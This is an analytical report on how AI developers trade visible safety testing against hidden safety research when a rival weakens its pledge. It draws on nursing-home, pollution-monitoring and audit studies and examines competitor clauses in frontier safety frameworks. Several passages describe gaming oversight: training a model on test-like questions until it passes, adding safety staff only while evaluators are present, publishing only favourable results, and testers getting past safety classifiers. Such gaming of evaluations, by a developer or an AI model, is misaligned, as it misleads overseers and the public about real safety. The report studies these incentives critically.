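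A's withdrawal can affect B's hidden work even if A keeps testing as before and B knows it. In that case x stays at 9, but customers may react to the news. If they stop rewarding published tests, B does 3 units of each kind of work, and its total falls from 7 to 6. If they double the reward, B does 7 units of visible work and 1 of hidden work, for a total of 8. A change in A's wording can therefore lead B to reassign its researchers even if no developer's models have become more or less dangerous.

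Suppose instead that B had taken A's testing for granted until the withdrawal and now thinks there is an even chance A has cut it by 3 units. The value of safety falls linearly in this example, so B should act as if A had cut 1.5. With the reward still at 3, x is 10.5, and B chooses 5.5 units of visible work and 2.5 of hidden work. This is more than B would want if A had cut nothing and less than if A had cut 3.

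The example treats a unit of hidden work as equal to a unit of visible work, but the two may differ in value to the public. Each unit of visible work added by a higher reward displaces half a unit of hidden work, so the higher reward does harm if a hidden unit is worth more than twice as much to the public as a visible one. If a hidden unit is worth three visible ones, B's work is worth 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 to the public when standing out brings a higher reward, but 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 when the reward disappears, even though B then does less work in total. If a hidden unit is worth only one and a half visible ones, the values are 11 and 10, so the public is better off when B stands out.

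The imbalance would be smaller if hidden work were partly visible. Suppose that, before A's cut, some results of hidden work eventually became public, so that each unit of it earned B a reward of 1.5, half as much as a unit of visible work. B would then do 4.5 units of visible work and 3 of hidden work, instead of 5 and 2.

### When visible and hidden work affect each other

So far, the amount of testing B does has no effect on how well its research goes or on what the research costs. In practice, if the same ten biologists design the published tests and study the model's dangers in private, an hour on one task leaves them with less time and energy for the other. But tests can also help research by showing what needs fixing. For example, B may learn from a failed test that its model ignores instructions in long conversations, and its researchers can then work on that fault.

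Let g be the amount by which each unit of visible work raises the value of each unit of hidden work, and the reverse. This adds gvh to B's payoff. A negative g means that the two kinds of work compete for resources, and a positive g means that they help each other. Solving the two conditions again gives

h = x/(3 − g) − (1 − g)r/((1 + g)(3 − g)),

for g between −1 and 3, as long as the answer isn't negative. A higher reward for visible work reduces hidden work if g is below 1, leaves it unchanged if g is exactly 1, and increases it if g is above 1. The table uses x = 9, the value before A's cut.

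| How the two kinds of work interact | g | Visible and hidden work without a reward | Visible and hidden work with a reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for staff | −0.5 | 2.6 and 2.6 | 6 and 0 |
| They don't interact | 0 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 2 |
| Tests help research a fair amount | 1 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 4.5 |
| Tests help research a lot | 2 | 9 and 9 | 11 and 10 |

When testing and hidden research compete for staff, a reward of 3 is enough to stop B's hidden research completely. When they help each other a lot, the same reward raises hidden research from 9 units to 10. Testing also makes B's models safer, so each unit of it makes research one unit less valuable. The reward raises hidden research only if testing helps research by more than this.

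The reversal also changes the effect of A's cut. With g at 2 and x at 12, B's hidden work falls from 13 units to 12 if customers stop giving the reward of 3. With g at 0, it would have risen from 3 units to 4. Customers who ignore published tests therefore encourage hidden research at a developer whose teams compete for staff, but discourage it at one whose researchers depend heavily on test results.

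Some evidence suggests that testing helps developers fix faults. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their classifiers after government testers got past them. Anthropic also says that a May 2025 report on its safeguards helped it understand the risks as well as inform the public. Neither case shows how large g is. A developer might also respond to a failed test by training its model on similar questions until it passes. That change would be window dressing if the underlying fault remained.

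B can organise its teams to reduce the competition between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who is free to group tasks into jobs should give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the others to another. It can then reward the measured work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. B could similarly give testing and research separate staff and budgets. Its leaders would still answer to customers and investors, though, and could move money between the budgets. A guaranteed share of computing power, like the one OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, protects hidden research only if the leaders honour the guarantee.

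Employers can also use rules instead of rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, employers should restrict employees' other activities most when their main work is hard to measure. They offer this as one explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies. For instance, B could forbid managers to borrow safety researchers for a product launch. This wouldn't show whether the researchers were doing good work, but it would remove one competing use of their time.

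### Choosing the right case for a real developer

Choosing between these cases first requires knowing what work A stopped and whom that work had protected. The value x could rise considerably if A cut research that every developer used, but would barely change if A cut only the tests of its own models. A's staff numbers and computing records would be better evidence of what it cut than the new wording of its pledge. B's assessment of A would also matter, even if it was wrong.

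The reward r is easier to study from inside B. Its sales staff would know whether customers ask for published tests, whether contracts require them and how often B loses business because it releases a model late. The relevant comparison is between their answers before and after A's withdrawal. A sudden rush of customers from A wouldn't by itself show that r had risen.

Release schedules would help show where race pressure falls. If launches wait for tests but never for research, the pressure falls on testing alone. If B also takes chips from safety research in the weeks before a launch, the pressure affects both testing and research. Work records could show whether the same people do both, and how many faults found in tests lead to a repair. These records would give rough evidence about g, although the number of repairs is a poor measure of their quality.

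Different cases may apply to different parts of the same company. B's tests for biological weapons might need the same scarce experts as its private research, while its researchers might get most of their ideas from its tests for dangerous behaviour by AI agents. The response may also change over time. B can shorten a test within a week, but hiring researchers takes months, so its visible work could fall well before its hidden work rises.

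Developers could reduce uncertainty about their hidden work by committing to a minimum amount of it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. If outsiders could check the figures, they would know the minimum the company was spending. But the company would then be rewarded for its number of safety researchers, and it could meet a staffing minimum by giving that title to people who do little safety research.

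## Evidence from industries where hidden effort was later measured

In the two-input example, a higher reward for published tests could draw B's staff away from hidden research or, if the tests helped the research enough, lead B to do more of that research. Nobody has measured which happens at an AI developer. In a few other industries, researchers later obtained payroll records, satellite data or independent pollution readings that let them compare firms' visible and hidden behavior.

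### A report card that covers part of the work

In April 2002, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, first in six states and then nationwide. The scores covered selected measures, such as the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. Inspectors checked roughly 190 aspects of each home about once a year and issued a citation for each one that fell below the minimum standard. Families could look up the citations too, but found them hard to compare.

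Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after nursing homes' new quality scores were published, quality improved on the aspects the scores covered and worsened on those they left out. There was no evidence that the homes devoted fewer resources to quality, so they seem to have shifted effort from unscored care to scored care. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores. These results fit the case in the two-input example where the reward for visible work rises.

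The shift may not have harmed residents. In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu points out that nobody knew how much each aspect of care contributed to residents' health. If the reported aspects mattered most, homes may have put limited resources to better use.

The companion paper also tests whether a charitable mission keeps homes from neglecting unreported quality. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, including 1,035 nonprofits. Because the scores came out earlier in some states, Lu could compare homes before and after publication with homes that the policy hadn't yet affected. Nonprofits shifted towards the reported aspects of quality as much as for-profit homes did. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported aspects.

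Nonprofits may still provide more hidden quality to begin with. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren, 2012) found that for-profit nursing homes in Minnesota provided lower quality, especially where residents and their families had difficulty observing it. The two results are compatible. A developer whose founders care deeply about safety could similarly do more hidden research than its rivals, yet move as many researchers as they do to testing when customers start to reward published tests.

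An experiment gives more direct evidence that rewards can cause such a shift. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied 126 workers in Chinese factories who were paid a bonus per item for some of their output. The workers produced more items at the expense of quality, which the bonus didn't reward. This supports the multitask theory for individual workers. A company's managers can respond to outside rewards in more ways, for example by hiring.

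### Effort that lasts as long as the inspection

Firms can also raise their effort for a few days without reducing it elsewhere. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll data from almost every American nursing home to track staffing around the annual inspection. On the day of the largest response, nurses worked 10.2 more hours per home than usual and nursing assistants 6.6 more. Hours returned to their usual level, or slightly below it, the day after the inspection ended.

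Homes also reduced the number of patients staff had to look after. Admissions fell by 9% on the peak day, and temporary discharges rose by 4%, mostly because homes sent patients to hospital and later took them back. Lu (2023) testified to the US Senate that healthcare providers may similarly select patients to improve their scores. A better result may therefore reflect an easier test instead of more work.

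Staff hours rose more in areas with more competition between homes, which Chen and Dillender think may strengthen the incentive to earn a good rating. They also rose more where more staff were available. Inspectors are supposed to arrive unannounced, but there are anecdotes of homes learning the dates in advance.

Air pollution monitors in the United States offer a cleaner comparison because many run only every sixth day, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a year ahead. If the readings are too high, a county can face tighter rules for its factories and lose federal money for roads. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

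Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual limit. Suppose pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 107 on each of the other five. The true average is 105.8, but the monitor records 100. If such a gap lasted, a county whose true average was 5% above the limit could appear to comply.

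Zou checked whether something other than monitoring could explain the pattern. He found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor had been retired. He also found none around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit, which suggests that places responded to possible penalties and not simply to the presence of a monitor.

After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it would have taken readings but changed little on other days. Places had apparently cut pollution on monitored days without polluting more on the others to compensate. The extra visible effort gave a misleading picture of the normal level of effort, but it doesn't seem to have displaced hidden effort as it did in Lu's nursing homes. An AI developer could create a similar impression by assigning extra staff to safety checks only while outside evaluators are present.

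The evidence is about places, so it doesn't show how any particular factory behaved. Local governments may have coordinated some of the response. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air quality warnings, in which they ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou attributes about 100 of 6,232 warnings to the monitoring schedule, so warnings probably explain only part of the gap.

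More frequent monitoring appears to narrow the gap. Around sites that monitored every third day, it was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs that some places could still exploit this schedule. The agency estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

Monitoring meant to be frequent can still fail if someone can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers have a similar opportunity when they decide which of their own test results to publish.

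### Audits that lowered real pollution

Better measurement can improve hidden performance as well as the record of it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to submit an annual report from an outside auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement with 473 plants.

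Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 84.5% of readings met the legal limits, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 55.7% did. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the independent readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

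The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system. For each of these plants, they chose an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as meeting the limits fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Paying auditors more, for instance, might have achieved little without the surprise checks.

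The plants then reduced their actual pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the others. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity and water, and had cut off a utility at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

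Auditors reported more pollution at plants under the new system, although these plants were cleaner. Anyone relying on the audit reports would have thought they were dirtier. A rival could make the same mistake about an AI developer that had started to test its models more honestly.

The survey measured the same pollutants as the auditors did, so it shows that plants improved even when no audit was under way, but not whether they neglected other kinds of pollution or safety. Chen and Dillender looked for wider effects of this kind in nursing homes that inspectors had cited for poor quality. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the aspect of care they covered, while those with vaguer criteria and lower fines had little effect. They found limited evidence of change in other aspects of care.

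Firms with higher visible quality can still have higher hidden quality. Chen and Dillender compared nursing homes' inspection ratings with patients' survival in 5.6 million cases. Because healthier patients might choose better homes, the researchers used differences in how close patients happened to live to highly rated and poorly rated ones. Staying in a highly rated home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2% of the average death rate. The relationship was stronger among homes that added fewer staff hours for the inspection.

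The ratings therefore helped to identify better homes despite the extra staffing on inspection days. They were only a rough guide, explaining 10.3% of the variation in the homes' effects on mortality. Published safety tests might similarly exaggerate every developer's care and still give outsiders some idea of who is more careful. But this wouldn't show that rewarding good test results improves a developer's hidden work, because a well-run company may be good at both.

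### A shared programme without penalties

The chemical industry is a closer parallel to AI in one way, because its companies made joint public promises to protect their shared reputation. Its American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the deadly 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, damaged public trust. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves, which encourages free riding.

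Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that a company can enjoy many of the benefits of an association without joining. A company that joins can share in the programme's good name while doing little to reduce its pollution. Customers and neighbours can easily see that it is a member, but find it much harder to see what it has changed inside its plants.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined whether pressure from other members was enough to prevent this. Supporters expected shared norms to make good practice routine, while critics expected companies to take advantage of a scheme that didn't punish them. The paper's findings supported the critics, and it concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Responsible Care lacked the backing that insurers and regulators gave the nuclear operators'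 institute.

The industry's overall improvement could have hidden the problem. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that chemical companies as a whole were becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An industry can therefore improve even if its shared programme contributes little. Similarly, safer AI models wouldn't by themselves show that developers' joint promises had worked.

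The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes put real pressure on their members, through campaign groups or the threat of government rules, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks. He also cited a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

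### Lessons for AI developers

The table matches four of these cases to situations that developer B might face. The matches are a matter of judgement because none of the studies involved AI.

| Case | Visible result | Hidden result | Nearest situation for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home scores (Lu) | Reported quality improved | Unreported quality deteriorated | Customers reward some published tests |
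| Nursing home inspections (Chen and Dillender) | Staff hours rose | Hours returned to normal or slightly below | Evaluators visit for a few days |
| Air monitoring (Zou) | Pollution fell on monitored days | Little change on other days | B knows when its safeguards will face a test |
| Gujarat audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Reported pollution rose | Real pollution fell | Evaluators no longer depend on B for work |

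These industries resemble AI development in some ways. Careful nursing and pollution control cost money, as safety research does, and outsiders struggle to see how much of either a firm does. Audits are imperfect in all these industries, and the inspected firm often has some control over what the inspector finds. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI developers to favour work that outsiders reward over hidden research, unless the rewarded work also helps the hidden research.

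The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to AI. Satellites can measure pollution almost every day, and enough people die in nursing homes for researchers to compare one home with another, but an AI developer might go years without a disaster whether or not it is careful. Gujarat's auditors also had fixed legal limits to check against, while AI evaluators have no comparably settled standard for how much alignment research is enough or what counts as a safe model.

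The incentives differ too. A neglected patient in one nursing home doesn't put patients in another at risk, and a dirty textile plant doesn't usually threaten its competitors' survival. These studies are therefore mostly about r, the reward for visible work in the two-input example, and give little evidence of how B would respond if A's cut changed x, the value to B of another unit of safety. Responsible Care comes closer because one company's accident could hurt the others' reputations, but even a severe chemical accident would leave most of the industry's plants intact.

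Above all, the firms in these studies were responding to a measurement or a shared programme, not to a rival withdrawing a promise. Chen and Dillender checked whether nursing homes changed after inspectors cited a nearby home, and found limited evidence that they did. But a citation is bad news about a rival's quality and often pushes that rival to improve, whereas a withdrawn pledge may mean the rival is about to do less.

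A closer test would need a large company to leave a programme such as Responsible Care while its competitors stayed. Researchers could then compare how those competitors' pollution changed after the departure with how it changed at similar companies that didn't compete with the one that left. They would also need to know whether the departing company had cut its own efforts.

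## Published rules for relaxing safeguards when a rival does

Studies of nursing homes and chemical plants can't show how a firm responds when a rival withdraws a promise, but several AI developers have published rules for part of that response. A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival does. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of these frameworks refer to competitors' models, openly or by implication. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

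### Risk compared with what

The clauses depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 1% with the models of 2023, is 4% with the models B's rivals now offer, and would be 5% if B released its new model without safeguards. The absolute risk after the release would be 5%. The marginal risk of the release would be four percentage points measured against the 2023 models, but only one measured against its rivals' current models.

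Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so it is easier to judge whether a model makes one more likely than to estimate the total chance. They are concerned about using competitors' models as the baseline, which is unusual in other fields. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut maintenance because another airline had more passenger deaths. Biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if many already work with a virus, though those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

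The European Union's code of practice seems to let a developer compare its model with another when deciding on security against theft, if anyone can download the other model's weights. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows this comparison for other safeguards.

### The wording at four companies

The table compares the clauses as they stood in October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

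| Company and date of framework | When the clause applies | What can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | The safeguards Anthropic requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires in that area of capability | No meaningful increase in overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support this |
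| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For example, its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | Recommended security levels | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk at all | None in the clause |

Microsoft and Amazon have looser wording. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond available tools, including models with downloadable weights. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

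Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. The other five companies added their own references to rivals between February and April 2025. Developers may have been following one another, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks then, which could also explain the timing. The evidence reviewed here doesn't show that any company copied Anthropic.

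OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 100, with developer A at 50 and developer B at 90. Under OpenAI's rule, B could drop almost to 50 but no further, and would have to tell the public. If two developers at 90 both followed this rule, neither could use the other to justify weakening its safeguards, because their safeguards would be equally strong. The decline would have to start with a less careful developer. If A then fell from 50 to 30, the minimum for everyone else would fall too. Anthropic's clause had no such minimum, so in principle Anthropic could have gone below the rival that triggered the change.

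Meta's rule differs because its definition of danger includes the comparison with rivals' models. If a terrorist could carry out the same plot with A's model, Meta's model doesn't reach the critical threshold. Meta then has no safeguard to lower or adjustment to announce, so outsiders may never learn that a rival's model affected the decision. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies this test.

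### The argument and its premises

Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. They argue that if a rival's model is as capable as a developer's own and has weaker safeguards, the developer's safeguards prevent little harm, because anyone they stop can use the rival's model instead. The developer can then relax its safeguards without making the world much less safe.

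Developers find the first premise hard to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that called for them. Another threshold is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. B would have to make a similar judgement about A from press releases and published test scores, which may exaggerate what A's model can do.

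The second premise requires B to judge A's safeguards, but B can see little beyond what A's model refuses. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as filtering a model's answers or training it to refuse. Williams and colleagues point out that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. B is likely to underestimate how careful A is, because B knows about its own hidden safeguards but can't see A's. This is especially likely if the mistake would save B money.

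OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation partly addresses this problem, and companies have occasionally evaluated one another's models. Neither company explains in its framework how it would make the comparison. The problem is much smaller if A has published its weights, because B can then download the model and test both its abilities and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

Even if B is right about A's model, the third premise may fail. Suppose 20 people a year try to get help with a weapon from B's model, and B's safeguards stop all of them while A's would stop nobody. B's safeguards prevent nothing only if all 20 would switch to A's model. Some might not know that A's model would help, and others might lack the computers or skills to run it. If 5 wouldn't switch, B's safeguards still stop a quarter of the attempts. That share could be larger if B's model is famous and A's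 is obscure.

Attackers can also use both models. If A's model is better at planning an attack and B's is better at writing the software for it, someone with unrestricted use of both may do more harm than someone with only one. B's safeguards would then still help against an attacker who already had A's model. Williams and colleagues think two unguarded models are probably more useful to attackers than one. They are less sure about the other conditions, and think switching is probably easy in most cases.

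The argument is weakest for accidents, because a user who receives dangerous advice from B's model wasn't looking for it and wouldn't have gone to A for it. Suppose bad health advice seriously harms one user in a million under weak safeguards and one in ten million under strong ones. A has 50 million users and weak safeguards, so its model harms 50 people. B has 200 million users and strong safeguards, so its model harms 20. If B relaxes its safeguards to A's level, its model harms 200 people and the total rises from 70 to 250, although B's model is then no more dangerous per user than A's. The risks of losing control of A's and B's models nearly add up, as in the earlier example with two 1% risks, and escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

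The developers' case is therefore strongest for protection against misuse when an equally capable model is free to download. B might reasonably ask why it should spend scarce money on a safeguard that every competent attacker can avoid. Williams and colleagues take this question seriously. They also mention that safeguards take time and money and may put a careful company at a disadvantage, a motive for relaxing them that no framework states openly. But stricter safeguards can have commercial benefits, such as customers' trust and a head start on future regulation.

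### Small exceptions that add up

A clause could gradually lower safety standards even if every developer judged its rivals correctly. Suppose each of ten developers accepts a change if it raises the industry's total risk by no more than 2%. If each makes one change at that limit, total risk rises by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). Each developer would have measured its change against a level of risk that already included the earlier changes. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem and also describe a faster version, in which one developer's defection leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

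A fixed baseline would expose the slow version. If developers compared their models with those of 2023, the tenth developer would see the full 22%. Anthropic now uses such a baseline for one threshold, which covers AI that helps with new biological weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". A rival's release therefore can't make Anthropic's next model look harmless by this test.

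The law may also discourage a developer from using its clause. A company that has recognised a danger and protected against it can't easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable. The defence that an attacker could have used a rival's model instead might also fail. Williams and colleagues compare it to a case in which a worker has been in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable. The brief doesn't attempt a full legal analysis.

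### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safety measures keep the risk acceptably low. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework combined this strict rule with an exception, the competitor clause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap between its plans and its recommendations grows with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons. For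 AI that could help expert teams make new ones, it recommends safeguards that even a well-resourced team couldn't reliably get around, but itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers.

An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic would still hold back a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. A table compares these commitments with the old policy.

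| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Required safeguards, or no training or deployment | Its own safety plans, with no commitment to delay |
| An equally capable rival has weaker safeguards | It might lower its required safeguards | Its own safety plans, with no commitment to delay |
| It has strong evidence that all equally capable rivals have contained catastrophic risk | Required safeguards, or no training or deployment | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, and delay if necessary |
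| It is clearly ahead of every rival | Required safeguards, or no training or deployment | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has done so or lost its lead |

The most important change is in the top row. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to conclude that a rival was careless before it could relax, so uncertainty about rivals left the strict rule in force. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. Suppose five rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. The chance of getting it about all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

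Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company paused while others kept going without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

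The race models support only part of this. In Gan's model, a developer that nearly stopped its capability research still lowered the risk of catastrophe considerably, though by much less than all three developers could have together. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on the possibility that the developer that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it. Gan leaves this possibility out. It is plausible, but any developer can believe it about itself.

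Critics also object that Anthropic gave up the strict rule before it needed to. The old clause already covered a careless rival that had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. However, Anthropic could always revise the old policy, so the strict rule was never as binding as it looked. A board member wrote, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that the company was moving away from tying itself to the mast. But a company that has to change its policy openly damages its reputation, and that prospect gave the old rule some force.

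Criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to go public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a November statement about the company's risk-taking, signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety publishes the newsletter and also organised the statement. The signatures indicate how widely people share the worry, but not whether the new policy has changed Anthropic's safety work.

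Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it added a passage, still in Version 3.4, clarifying that it remains free to pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover and "would strongly consider" doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November. The written commitments are therefore a poor guide to the most Anthropic will do.

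### Risk Reports and roadmaps

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause but promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks, which always include those that do large-scale research without supervision. The report must describe the safeguards in place and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also promises to keep its practice in line with that description or disclose noteworthy changes. This pledge concerns existing safeguards, whereas the old policy's pledge depended on safeguards that Anthropic might have to invent.

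The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on monitoring of internal use, the security of model weights and the limits of the company's own analysis. Parts of the public version are redacted. Anthropic's rules used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete text, but in July the company reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees.

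In these reports, Anthropic must still compare its safeguards with competitors' if it considers the industry-wide risk high and defends its decision to go ahead partly by pointing to their models. In that case, it must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and say what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and one designated officer normally approve a report. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Anthropic's rule sets a procedure but, unlike OpenAI's clause, no minimum level of protection relative to the rival.

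Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for safety work. The company says these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. This is limited evidence of Anthropic's overall effort because the company chose the goal and judged the result, but it does show that hidden work on safeguards continued after the pause commitment was removed.

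### What the clauses imply about B's response

With a competitor clause, B announces in advance that it may treat its safeguards and A's as strategic complements, weakening its own if A's become much weaker. B's response would probably be sudden rather than gradual, because a small cut by A leaves A's safeguards "comparable" (OpenAI's word) and doesn't permit B to change anything, while a larger cut could release B from much of its obligation at once.

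B publicly justifies relaxing its safeguards by saying that attackers will use the least protected model. As in the earlier weakest-link example, this gives B a reason to follow A's cut even if it has no customers to lose. Race pressure can produce the same cut, but the two motives can affect different safeguards. A developer concerned only with wasted effort would relax the safeguards that attackers can avoid by using a less protected model, but keep those against accidents, which still protect its own users. A developer that wanted to release models sooner would have reason to relax both.

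A clause might also deter A from cutting its safeguards, if A expects B to follow. But the deterrent is weak if the weakest-link argument is correct. With the same gains and costs as in that example, A's payoff falls from 32 to 20 when it drops from 4 to 2, whether or not B follows. A loses nothing more when B relaxes, because B's extra protection no longer protects anyone once A has cut. B's threat can influence A only if B's safeguards would still do some good after A's cut, or if B would win business from A by relaxing them.

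Version 3.0 also contains rules for strengthening safeguards in response to rivals. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals, and to make a significant effort to copy any rival's better safeguard that it could introduce at similar cost. Its chief executive believes the pressure to improve safeguards is already strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always became more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and it applies to practices that recruits can see.

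None of these clauses determines what happens to hidden work. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards in a particular capability area, and Google DeepMind's covers security levels. Neither sets a rule for the number of alignment researchers or their share of computing power. If B relaxed a filter and freed ten engineers, it could move them to safety research or to a product team, and its public announcement would be the same either way.

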